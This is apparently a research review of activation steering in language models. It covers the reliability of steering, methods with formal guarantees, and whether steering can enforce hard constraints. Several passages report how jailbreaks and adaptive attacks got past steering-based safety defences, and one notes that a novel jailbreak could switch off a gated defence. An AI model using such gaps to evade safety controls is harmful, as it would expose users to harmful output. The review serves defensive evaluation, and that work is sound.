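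These correlations may also partly reflect the length of the steering vectors. A longer vector raises the signal-to-noise ratio, and it also raises steerability unless the researcher first scales all the vectors to the same length.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what the measures detect by creating artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio and directional agreement both correlated with how closely the computed vector matched that direction (rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.90). Neither was related to the largest overlap between features. This supports the idea that steering often fails because the vector misses the right direction. However, the simulation assumes that a right direction exists, which may not be true for every behaviour in a real model.

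### Why separation might predict some results and not others

By contrast, a study of 50 behaviours found that separation measures do not predict steering success. The choice of measure could explain some of the disagreement. Even within Bhattarai and Alhanai's study, the signal-to-noise ratio predicted steerability well, but intrinsic dimension hardly predicted it.

The choice of behaviours could also matter. If the pairs for every behaviour separate well, separation varies too little to explain why some behaviours respond better to steering than others. In Braun's datasets, the overlap between groups ranged from slight to heavy, which makes a relationship between separation and steering easier to find.

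How researchers define success may matter even more. Braun measured the scores of answer options, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai. These scores are close to the activations used to compute the vector, whereas a judge who reads whole answers measures something else. Im and Li tested the same seven behaviours with multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers, so their results allow a comparison. For refusal, changing from negative to positive steering raised the average probability of the matching option from 23% to 88%, the largest change of the seven, but raised the judge's score for open-ended answers by only 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. For Newcomb's problem, the change was the smallest of the seven on multiple-choice questions and the largest in open-ended answers, at 2.66 points.

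Across all seven behaviours, the rank correlation between steering's effect on answer options and its effect on open-ended writing is about −0.46. This could easily be chance with so few behaviours. Im and Li also used different steering strengths and recomputed the vectors for open-ended questions. Still, success on answer options predicted success in writing poorly, so a measure that predicts one needn't predict the other. To settle this, researchers would have to calculate the same separation measures for one set of behaviours and score both kinds of answer.

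### Layers, strengths and longer text

Tan and colleagues tried steering at every layer and found that the best one was remarkably consistent across datasets, so they used layer 13 for all behaviours in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen. Im and Li also found that the effect rose towards the middle layers of their Llama model and then declined. A developer who steers a new concept in a familiar model can start from a known layer, but has to search again for each new model.

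Steering strength is harder to transfer. A multiplier of 1 changes the activations by a different amount for each vector, because vectors from inconsistent pairs are shorter. Raising the multiplier to compensate also amplifies any irrelevant direction left in the vector. Tan and colleagues summarised steering's effect on each input with a straight line over a narrow range of strengths, so a good slope doesn't show that steering keeps working beyond that range.

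Tests with one-token answers leave out most of what happens in ordinary use. Im and Li computed new vectors for their open-ended test, so its results don't show whether a vector from multiple-choice questions carries over to long text. The hallucination vector in *How Far Can You Steer?* stopped working as intended in free writing, so other vectors may also fail there.

Conversations add another difficulty because each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so one bad reply can make the vector work less well on later ones. If steering works on 75% of replies and failures are independent, a four-reply conversation will have no failures about 32% of the time. If every reply fails in some conversations and none fails in the rest, the figure is 75%. Experiments that score single replies can't distinguish between these cases. Herbster and colleagues did test conversations with several turns,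 but their finding about repeated text concerns quality, not how often steering fails from one turn to the next.

### Staying on target when conditions change

A vector may keep its intended effect in a new setting and still cause new side effects there. Goyal and Daumé tested this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) with overrefusal, a model's tendency to reject harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. A developer may want to reduce these refusals without making the model help with real attacks.

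Steering is specific to the extent that it changes only what it is meant to change. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour, here refusing harmful requests, stays the same. Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also persists when conditions change, such as under a jailbreak.

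They compared five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. To protect safety, they included refusals of harmful requests among the positive examples or, in one method, removed the part of the vector that overlapped with the direction for justified refusal. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests, first alone and then with each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front (2,500 combinations). The table shows the results for difference in means, before and after steering. The first column of results is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered, and the other two are safety scores out of 100 from a model trained to detect harmful content.

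| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

With jailbreaks, safety fell by 5 to 30 points for all five methods in all four models, though a developer who looked only at the first two columns might consider the vector safe for most of these models. General abilities mostly held up, though one trained vector lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy by 29 points. Every method except the one behind that vector also reduced overrefusal on a harder set of harmless requests, so the intended effect was more robust than the model's safety.

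Goyal and Daumé attribute the result to where the activations lie. In a two-dimensional plot of one layer in Qwen, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model answer requests in that region will also make it answer harmful requests with jailbreaks. The plot leaves out most of the activation space, but the explanation fits how jailbreaks are supposed to work, which is by disguising harmful requests.

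A simpler explanation, which may be partly right, is that jailbreaks had already brought the models close to answering, so a little steering was enough to make them comply. But it can't account for the results on Gemma, which steering made safer on plain harmful requests and less safe on jailbroken ones.

The researchers had chosen the steering strength using plain harmful requests, so the selection did not penalise vulnerability to jailbreaks. Adding known jailbreaks to that step could help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the benefit may not extend to new attacks. The experiment covers only one behaviour, and steering others may have less dangerous side effects, but it shows that developers have to test side effects under changed conditions as well as the intended effect.

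### From the average to the next input

Directional agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio each give one number for a whole set of training pairs. They can help developers choose which concepts to steer, which can reduce failures considerably. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs were anti-steerable on the six most steerable datasets, depending on the prompt format, compared with about a third overall.

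Developers can't use either measure to predict which inputs will fail, because each has only one value for the whole dataset. Even a perfect correlation with average steerability would explain none of the variation within a dataset. In the example with an average effect of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a measure that predicted the average perfectly would give 0.2 for every input, including the quarter that get worse.

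Braun compared steering vectors built from different prompt formats. Datasets that were easy to steer with one format's vector were generally easy to steer with another's, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. The correlations were much weaker for individual inputs, and negative for some pairs. An input that one vector moves the wrong way may therefore respond well to another vector for the same behaviour.

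On the most reliable of Braun's 36 datasets, steering still moved about 3% of inputs the wrong way, and the dataset's directional agreement doesn't show which ones. Predicting the effect of steering on a particular input requires information about that input. Im and Li's results suggest that it matters whether the unsteered model already shows the behaviour. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can also run the model with and without steering and compare the scores, but someone has to judge a long answer after the model has written it.

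## Steering methods with proofs, and what the proofs cover

Some researchers have responded to unreliable steering by designing methods with proofs. A useful guarantee has to specify which inputs it covers, which property of the output it concerns, and how likely that property is to hold. For example, "On every prompt, the model never writes a patient's name" specifies all three. A benchmark result, such as a 99% cut in leaks, doesn't guarantee how the model will behave on new prompts.

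*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) reserves the word "control" for methods with a formal guarantee and uses "steering" for methods that push towards an outcome without one. By that definition, adding a difference-in-means vector is steering, not control.

### Keeping an activation inside a region

LiSeCo, short for linear semantic control, trains a linear probe at each chosen layer to predict a score for the text, such as its toxicity. The developer sets an allowed range. If the probe's score is already in the range, the method does nothing. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change that brings the score into range. If w is the probe's vector of weights and a·w has to be at least c, that change is

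((c − a·w)/(w·w)) w

For a = (1,1), w = (3,4) and c = 12, a·w is 7, so the change is (0.6,0.8). The new activation is (1.6,1.8), and its dot product with w is 12.

This guarantee holds with certainty for every input, but it applies to a probe's score inside the model. To extend it to text, Cheng and Amo Alonso have to assume that the output's true score is a function of the layer's activation, which they acknowledge is a strict assumption. They tested the method on toxicity, sentiment and choice of language to see how well control of activations carries over to text.

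### Barrier functions

BarrierSteer, a method from February 2026, can draw curved boundaries between safe and unsafe activations, while a linear probe can only draw flat ones. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, adapted it from control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep robots and other moving systems within safe limits. A barrier function b gives each state a number that is zero or more if the state is safe. The controller limits how fast b may fall, tightens that limit as b approaches zero, and makes b rise if it is negative.

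An engineer can often write down the function for a robot, such as the distance to a wall minus a safety margin, but nobody can write one down for harmful text. Tran and colleagues therefore train small neural networks on activations from safe and unsafe responses. Every network should give a safe activation a non-negative value, and at least one should give an unsafe activation a negative value. By default, the method uses four networks and steers at layer 20.

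They then merge the functions b₁ to b_K into one:

B(a) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ bₖ(a))

B is never larger than the smallest bₖ, so if B is at least zero, all the separate conditions hold. κ determines how conservative the merged function is. With κ = 100 and two functions that both equal 0.005, B is −0.0019, so the activation counts as slightly unsafe under the merged function even though it counts as safe under both separate functions.

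The method steers a token only if at least one separate condition fails. Let m be the movement from the previous token's activation to the current one, a, and let g be the gradient of B at a, the direction in which B rises fastest. The method replaces m with the closest movement u that satisfies

g·u + αB(a) ≥ 0

Here α is the strength of the correction. The solution is a formula, so the method doesn't need to search for it:

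u = m + g × max(0, −αB(a) − g·m)/(g·g)

The new activation is the previous token's activation plus u. Suppose α is 0.01, the value used in the main experiments, and B changes almost linearly between the two tokens. If B falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the correction brings it back to 0.505. If it falls from −0.5 to −0.6, the correction brings it only to −0.494. The correction is therefore large when a response has just left the safe region, but small when it was already outside.

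The theorem about this correction has two assumptions. First, the separate functions and B must be continuously differentiable, meaning their gradients change without jumps. Tran and colleagues ensure this by using smooth networks. Second, over a single step, the activation must change at a limited rate (locally Lipschitz), and the difference between consecutive activations must closely approximate that change.

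Under these assumptions, u satisfies the condition above. In the local model, an activation inside the merged safe region stays inside. For an activation outside, the violation, −B, shrinks to at most e^−α times its original value, a reduction of at least about 1% when α is 0.01.

The algorithm does not quite match the proof. The proof treats u as a movement that starts from the activation being corrected, while the algorithm starts it from the previous token's activation. For example, if B rises from −0.6 to −0.5 without correction, the condition already holds, so the algorithm changes nothing and leaves the violation at 0.5. Tran and colleagues say that a corrected activation may still be outside the safe region and that the method has no worst-case guarantee.

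They tested the method on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and automated jailbreak attacks. They trained on 320 harmful behaviours and tested on 80 others, using the same nine attack methods for both. They also tested it against an adaptive attack that they left out of training, which searches for prompts that work while the defence is running. The table shows percentages before and after steering, and its last two columns give the refusal rate on harmless requests and accuracy on GSM8K.

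| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28 → 32 | 74 → 74 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20 → 21 | 64 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 42 → 43 | 21 → 21 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 28 → 29 | 25 → 13 |

BarrierSteer stopped almost all of the known attacks, more than any other method in the comparison. On Gemma, though, the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time, and its success rate had a standard deviation of 23 points between runs.

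Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K roughly halved, to 13%. It was also 13% at a tenth of the steering strength, so strength is unlikely to be the reason. Vector addition and two other methods that change activations at the same layer also scored 12–13%, so the cause may be something the methods share. Raising α to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen to under 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless requests and its MMLU accuracy fell from 56% to 38%.

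In another experiment, Tran and colleagues separately trained 14 functions, one for each category of harm, such as fraud or hate speech. A single function reduced harmful responses from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and merging all 14 reduced them to 0.9%. They present this as consistent with the theorem, but at their setting of κ = 0.01, B can reach zero only if the 14 values average at least (ln 14)/0.01, or about 264. Training does not reward values above zero, so the merged safe region may be almost empty. A very negative B also leads to a larger correction, which could explain the drop to 0.9% without the theorem.

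### Leaving harmless inputs unchanged

Other methods try to guarantee that steering won't affect inputs that don't need it. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed steering vector with a matrix Δ that computes a vector from each activation:

a′ = a + λΔa

Here λ is the steering strength. Sheng and colleagues want Δa to be zero for harmless prompts and equal to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. They get the zeros by restricting Δ to the null space of the harmless activations, the set of directions along which those activations have no component. Because Δ is linear, it also gives zero for any weighted sum of the sampled harmless activations, so the guarantee extends to the whole subspace they span.

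A large enough set of real activations will usually have some component along every direction. Suppose two harmless prompts have the activations (4,0.1) and (4,−0.1). These span the whole plane, so the only steering matrix that leaves both exactly unchanged is the zero matrix, which can't steer anything. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat harmless activations as if they had no component along the directions where they are smallest, which in this example is the direction of the second number.

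Suppose a harmful prompt has the activation (2,2). The matrix that maps this activation to r multiplies r by half of an activation's second number. The two harmless prompts now receive 0.05r and −0.05r, both close to zero. But a new harmless prompt at (3,1.5) would receive 0.75r, and a disguised harmful prompt at (3,0.1) would receive only 0.05r.

In practice, the approximation protected capability well. The next table compares AlphaSteer with adding a fixed refusal vector to every prompt. Each cell gives the result without steering, with the fixed vector and with AlphaSteer. Capability is the average score on four tests, one of harmless requests that sound dangerous, one of general instructions and two of mathematics.

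| Model | Jailbreaks resisted (%) | Capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 / 100 / 92 | 67 / 29 / 67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 / 100 / 97 | 78 / 20 / 76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25 / 99 / 98 | 64 / 2 / 62 |

The constraint applies only to harmless prompts. For harmful ones, Sheng and colleagues fit Δ by least squares, which doesn't guarantee a refusal. On Llama, 37% of jailbreaks written in a cipher still succeeded. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a worse trade-off for AlphaSteer than for its own method on three models, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B. Each paper's results favour the method it introduces, so it's uncertain which is better.

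### Deciding whether to steer

Conditional steering is a simpler way to protect harmless inputs. If its detector doesn't fire, the model is guaranteed to write exactly what it would have written without steering. But this guarantee doesn't cover harmless inputs that set off the detector. When Sheng and colleagues tested CAST, an early version of conditional steering, all three models scored zero on both mathematics tests. The researchers attribute this to the detector, which classified mathematics problems as malicious and made the models refuse them.

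*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors on datasets that were not used to build them. CAST, which applies a threshold at a single layer, fired on many mathematics problems. Latent Guard, which compares each prompt with typical harmful and harmless examples, missed many harmful prompts. The paper's own detector averages the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction over all layers, and fires if the average is positive. It separated the datasets more consistently. But it measures the model's tendency to refuse, and jailbreaks work by removing that tendency, so the detector could miss the attacks that most need steering.

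In July 2026, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, introduced COBRAS, which weakens steering on prompts unlike the examples used to build it. COBRAS scores how far a prompt's activation lies from those examples, then finds r, the share of familiar reference prompts that lie closer. The steering strength is multiplied by

min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p))

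where p is a threshold the developer chooses. With p = 0.9, a prompt further out than 80% of the reference prompts gets full steering, one further out than 95% gets half, and one further out than all of them gets none. COBRAS computes this factor once, at the end of the prompt, and uses it for the whole response.

Dalili and colleagues fitted the method to TruthfulQA and then tested it on MMLU and GSM8K. Accuracy on both stayed close to the unsteered models' accuracy, while several other methods reduced it a lot. On Llama 3.1 8B, the TruthfulQA score, which is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, rose from 43% to 68%. A simpler version of the gate also protected MMLU and GSM8K accuracy when they added it to three other steering methods, but it lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 to 4.5 points across the four methods they tested.

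Turning steering off on unfamiliar prompts makes sense when the aim is to preserve capability, but it could be dangerous in a safety defence. A new style of jailbreak would be unfamiliar, so it would turn the defence off.

### Statistical guarantees

Conformal methods provide guarantees that hold with a stated probability. They require calibration cases, which are examples with known outcomes, and they assume that these cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. They make no assumptions about how the model works.

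*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) applies this to a gate that decides when to steer, although it steers a robot's model with language instead of changing activations. A learned function scores how much steering is likely to help in each case, and the gate allows steering only when the score is above a threshold. The threshold comes from the calibration cases where steering made the robot perform worse. For an error rate of 5% and m of these harmful cases, it is their kth lowest score, where k is 0.95(m + 1) rounded up. With 99 harmful cases, k is 95. A new harmful case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so there is at most a 5% chance that it scores above the threshold and the gate wrongly allows steering. The method needs at least 19 harmful cases, because with fewer, k is larger than m.

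A developer could do the same for activation steering by collecting anti-steerable inputs and training a scoring function to recognise them. The guarantee would limit how often the gate steers such inputs, but if the scoring function is poor, the gate would also block steering on many inputs where it works.

Another option is to calibrate the steering strength with conformal risk control, which limits the average loss on new cases. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses this method to balance competing objectives in language models. If each failure counts as 1 and there are 99 calibration cases, a strength meets a 5% limit if it fails on at most 4 of them. But the proof requires that the loss never increases as the strength rises. Steering doesn't meet this condition, because raising the strength on an anti-steerable input can turn a success into a failure.

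*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) handles a similar problem by replacing the loss with a version that can't increase. For steering, this would mean counting a strength as failing on an input if any higher strength fails on it. The guarantee would be valid but possibly useless. If the highest strength fails on a third of inputs, every strength counts as failing on at least a third, so none can meet a 5% limit.

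These methods can measure the loss on the text itself. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, for example, calibrates with texts annotated for factual accuracy. But the guarantee is an average over cases like those in the calibration set, so a 5% error rate could include failures on every request about one medicine. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers' prompts, which are chosen to cause failures and so are not exchangeable with ordinary ones.

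*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which concerns small models that hand difficult steps to a larger one, notes that the steps of a single task may not be exchangeable either. The same applies to the tokens of a response, since each depends on the ones before it. A developer would therefore need to calibrate on whole responses, which requires many more texts.

### From a safe activation to a safe sentence

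All the proofs about activations depend on something learned from examples. In BarrierSteer, a classifier labels each training response as safe or unsafe, and every token gets the same label as its response, so even a harmless opening word is labelled unsafe if the rest of the response is harmful. Tran and colleagues used the same classifier to judge the final results. If the classifier fails to recognise some type of harm, the barrier functions won't learn to prevent it and the test won't detect it.

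A barrier function's value for a steered activation is also usually an extrapolation. Tran and colleagues trained the functions on activations from unsteered responses, but according to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, steering almost always produces activations that no prompt can produce. For the same reason, testing the unsteered model with many prompts doesn't show how later layers will respond to steered activations.

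The proofs would cover only part of the process even if the learned region were perfect. BarrierSteer's theorem covers a single step at one layer. AlphaSteer's constraint is exact only for activations in the span of its harmless examples, and only before the approximation that makes steering possible. The theory behind COBRAS explains where its steering direction comes from in a limiting case with simplified settings, and Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the practical method is optimal.

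The last gap is between the activation and the text. After BarrierSteer corrects an activation at layer 20, the remaining layers still process it before the model selects a token. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the learned functions can classify an activation as safe even when it leads to unsafe text. Safety can also depend on the whole response, since individually harmless steps can add up to dangerous instructions.

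The adaptive attacks that succeeded on Gemma could have exploited any of these gaps. The functions may have misjudged the activations, the corrections may have been too small to bring them into the safe region, or later layers may have produced harmful text from activations inside it. Researchers could narrow this down by recording B after each correction in the harmful responses. If B was negative, the correction was too small. If B was positive throughout, the learned region included activations that lead to harmful text, and a stronger push would not have helped.

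## Whether steering can enforce hard constraints

The argument that steering suits only soft behavioural shifts, where some exceptions are tolerable, has four premises:

1. A hard constraint must hold on every output.
2. Steering makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, but rules none of them out.
3. The effect varies between inputs, so some outputs will still break the constraint.
4. Raising the steering strength to remove these exceptions costs too much capability before the last one disappears.

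If all four are true, a developer can use steering to make a chatbot warmer but shouldn't rely on it to keep patients' records private.

The argument in this form is an inference from the evidence on steering. Bas and Novak (2025) draw a related conclusion in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, where they call steering a "powerful tool for mood regulation" but consider it unreliable for "factual or identity-based constraints". They separate traits from knowledge, whereas the argument here depends on the difference between requirements that tolerate exceptions and those that don't.

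A steering vector's effect varies between inputs, and on anti-steerable inputs it is the opposite of what was intended. In *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) attribute such failures to an assumption behind every fixed vector that the same direction strengthens a concept in all contexts.

### Why a lower probability is not a ban

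Token probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so steering can make a forbidden token less likely but cannot reduce its probability to zero. Suppose the token has a 1% chance of appearing at each step, and steering lowers its score by 5 relative to all the others. Its odds fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which leaves a chance of about 0.007% per step. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the forbidden token then has about a 6.6% chance of appearing at least once, whereas without steering it would almost certainly appear.

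This calculation assumes that the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so a forbidden token never appears if another token always scores higher. Steering could then satisfy a constraint on every output. But its effect varies between inputs, so the developer would have to show that the forbidden token never scores highest on any prompt, including anti-steerable ones. Even BarrierSteer's theorem covers only one step at one layer, not the generated text.

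### How low a failure rate has to be

Even a developer who accepts occasional failures needs the failure rate to be very low if the model is used often. If each response has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that 1,000 responses contain no failure is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. For a 95% chance of no failures in 1,000 responses, the rate must be no higher than about one in 19,500.

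Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing. Suppose a developer tests 300 prompts and sees no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass that test about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures per million responses at that limit |
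|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 51 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These limits apply only if the tests resemble actual use. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* points out that researchers mostly evaluate steering in artificial settings such as multiple-choice questions. Failures may also cluster on a few prompts, and an attacker who finds one of those prompts can cause a failure every time.

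### Fifty behaviours from personality to punctuation

Bas and Novak tested whether the type of behaviour determines how well steering works. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours by adding difference-in-means vectors at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour. The table compares steering with a prompt that told the same model which role to play.

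| Category | Example | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

In the fifth category, style and format, steering produced double spacing effectively but often did worse than the prompt at making the model write in capital letters.

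Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A vector can make a model sound more anxious whatever the topic, but imitating Marie Curie also requires facts about her life. The model evidently had those facts, because it scored 89.1 when prompted, but adding one vector at one layer apparently did not make it use them.

The researchers also varied the steering strength from 1 to 20. Most behaviours became stronger at low strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones and then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the highest strengths. These results support the premise about steering strength. They also suggest that, past the peak, a developer who steers harder to eliminate exceptions gets less of the intended behaviour as well as worse text. A minority of behaviours, mostly to do with format or style, did benefit from stronger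 steering. With more training examples, steering towards the vegan persona could also be stronger before quality collapsed.

The shape of the curve is more convincing than the ranking of categories, because the paper gives two conflicting rankings. In the experiment on strength, persona archetypes and formats reached the highest peaks. Personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower, but in the comparison with prompting they ranked ahead of archetypes. The two experiments may have used different strengths or averaged results differently. Bas and Novak also report that steering cut average relevance to 44, compared with about 80 for prompting, but this average covers all trials and may include strengths that no developer would choose.

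In the same study, separation between positive and negative examples did not predict steering success, with a correlation of −0.045 across the 50 behaviours. The paper describes this measure in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores, so it may not be comparable with the measures that predicted success in other studies.

Even the best category's average of 90.8 doesn't show how many responses failed. Measuring exceptions requires a test with a clear pass or fail.

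### Constraints that a program can check

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024), Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues used the instruction-following benchmark IFEval to test steering four models towards rules about format, length and the use of particular words. They call these "hard constraints", meaning specific, low-level rules. They did not claim that steering would satisfy them every time.

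For each rule, they compared the activations on requests with and without an instruction such as "ensuring the output is valid JSON". They then adjusted the steering strength at every token so that the activation's value along the steering direction matched its typical value with the instruction present. If the typical value was 8 and the current value was 3, they added 5.

Without instructions in the prompt, the models followed the format rules by accident about 10% of the time. Steering raised this rate to about 30% in three models and 14% in Mistral 7B. When the prompt contained the instruction, steering noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models.

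Steering failed on a rule that required the response to end with a particular sentence, which differed from prompt to prompt. The vector was an average over all these sentences, so it couldn't specify the right one. Steering also failed for forbidden words, because a vector computed from instructions such as "ensure the word does not appear" raised the word's score. Stolfo and colleagues solved this by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it.

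Increasing the steering strength tended to shorten the output gradually. In one example, Phi-3 wrote a film plot of 324 words without steering, 203 at a strength of 10 and 23 at a strength of 40. But the plot had nine sentences at a strength of 5 and ten at a strength of 10, so a developer couldn't guarantee a limit of nine sentences by adjusting the strength alone.

Later methods do much better. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that an instruction in the prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained a steering vector whose strength varies in the same way. For an activation a, the strength is proportional to

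max(0, a·w + b)

where training sets both w and b. The table shows the percentage of format rules followed, averaged over rule types, when they steered a single layer. The last column gives a judge's coherence score out of 100 for prompting alone and for the combination.

| Model | Neither | Steering | Prompting | Both | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 62.8 | 72.5 | 89.8 | 84.6 → 82.2 |
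| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 83.2 | 88.6 → 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 85.5 | 81.5 → 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 66.1 | 85.7 | 93.1 | 94.8 → 94.6 |

With steering alone, every model broke at least a third of the rules. This is partly because five of the test's twelve rule types include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector can't express. Without those five, steering one layer beat prompting in two of the four models. Combining steering with prompting is clearly the best option in the table, but at its 93.1% success rate, ten independent responses would all follow the rules only about 49% of the time.

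*DIAL* (October 2026) makes it possible to test one method on both soft shifts and checkable constraints. It trains a small network to adjust activations based on the text of an instruction and a chosen level of adherence. Level 1 is meant to have the same effect as putting the instruction in the prompt. If that would triple the probability of one token relative to another, level 2 is meant to multiply the ratio by nine, and level 0.5 by about 1.7.

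Adjustable steering worked well for personas. On Gemma 2 9B, the average persona score was 12 out of 100 without an instruction, 76 at level 1 and 91 at level 2, close to the 92.5 achieved by prompting. On IFEval, where a prompt passes only if the response follows every instruction in it, steering alone passed at most 57% of prompts in any of six models, and steering combined with prompting passed at most 85.6%. The training data covered every type of instruction in IFEval and included 376 of its 541 requests, so the IFEval figures may be higher than they would be on unfamiliar tasks.

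Raising the steering level didn't eliminate failures to follow instructions. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting alone passed 73.6% of IFEval prompts. Adding steering at level 0.5 raised this to 78.0%, but the pass rate fell to 75.6% at level 1, 73.8% at 1.5 and 71.2% at 2, which was worse than prompting alone. *DIAL* still suggests that companies could set an adherence level for a policy such as giving no investment advice. That makes sense if a company wants its chatbot to be more cautious, but not if every breach is an offence.

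### Protecting capability can let violations through

Stronger steering often reduces capability, but the size of the loss depends on the method. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compares methods that make a model pay more attention to the instruction in its prompt. It tests them on mathematics problems with a required answer format. The table gives the percentage of answers in the right format and the percentage with the right result.

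| Method | Format followed | Mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| PASTA | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| SpotLight | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| Kang and Kim's method | 99.1 | 86.9 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9 | 87.1 |

The earlier methods, PASTA and SpotLight, achieved nearly perfect formatting but made the mathematical answers much less accurate. Kang and Kim's method achieved the same formatting without this loss, so the premise that removing exceptions always sacrifices too much capability is too strong. But worked examples in the prompt did equally well without steering, and a 99.1% success rate still means nine failures in 1,000 answers.

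Kang and Kim protect capability by comparing each steered prediction with the unsteered one. They accept the steered model's top token only if the unsteered model assigned it at least a certain fraction of the probability it assigned its own top token. Otherwise they steer fewer layers, and if no steered prediction qualifies, they use the unsteered one.

This safeguard can fail where a constraint most needs enforcing, because it keeps the original model's choice whenever that model is confident, even if the choice breaks the constraint. Suppose the fraction is one tenth, and the original model gives a probability of 0.9 to a token that breaks the rule and 0.05 to one that follows it. The ratio is about 0.06, which is below one tenth, so the method rejects the steered choice and the model breaks the rule.

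Steering with a vector made for another purpose can make a model worse at following instructions. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) used IFEval to test a direction related to how models comply with prompts about values. Overall accuracy fell from 30.3% to 14.6% in Llama 3.1 8B but rose slightly in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 28.5% to 30.4%.

### Enforcing a rule outside the model

A developer can enforce a rule about form without changing the model's activations. In grammar-constrained decoding, the developer writes a formal grammar that defines which strings are valid, such as the rules of JSON. Before the model chooses each token, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid string and sets the probability of all others to zero. Suppose the model gives the word "Sure" a probability of 0.7, an opening brace 0.2 and everything else 0.1. If a valid answer must begin with an opening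 brace, the brace's probability becomes 1, whatever the prompt or the activations.

The guarantee covers only the form of the output, so a valid record can still contain the wrong dose of a medicine. A response can also reach its maximum length before the final bracket, so the developer has to reject unfinished responses.

Permission checks limit the actions a model can take and the information it can access, rather than the text it writes. If a hospital's database releases only the records the logged-in user is allowed to see, the model can't leak the others, because they never enter its input. A program can also block any payment above a set amount that the model tries to make. But a permission check can't control how the model uses the information and actions it is allowed. A model with permission to read a record and send an email could include private details from the record in an email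 to an approved recipient.

A developer can also check the finished response and withhold it if it breaks a rule. This could enforce every IFEval rule, since *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) notes that deterministic code can evaluate them all. The user then never sees a violation, but may get no answer.

Steering helps here by making failures less frequent. Gemma 2 9B failed 14.3% of the time with prompting alone and 6.9% with prompting and steering. If the model gets three independent attempts, all three fail about 0.29% of the time without steering and 0.03% with it. In practice, all three attempts would often fail on the same difficult prompt, so the benefit could be much smaller.

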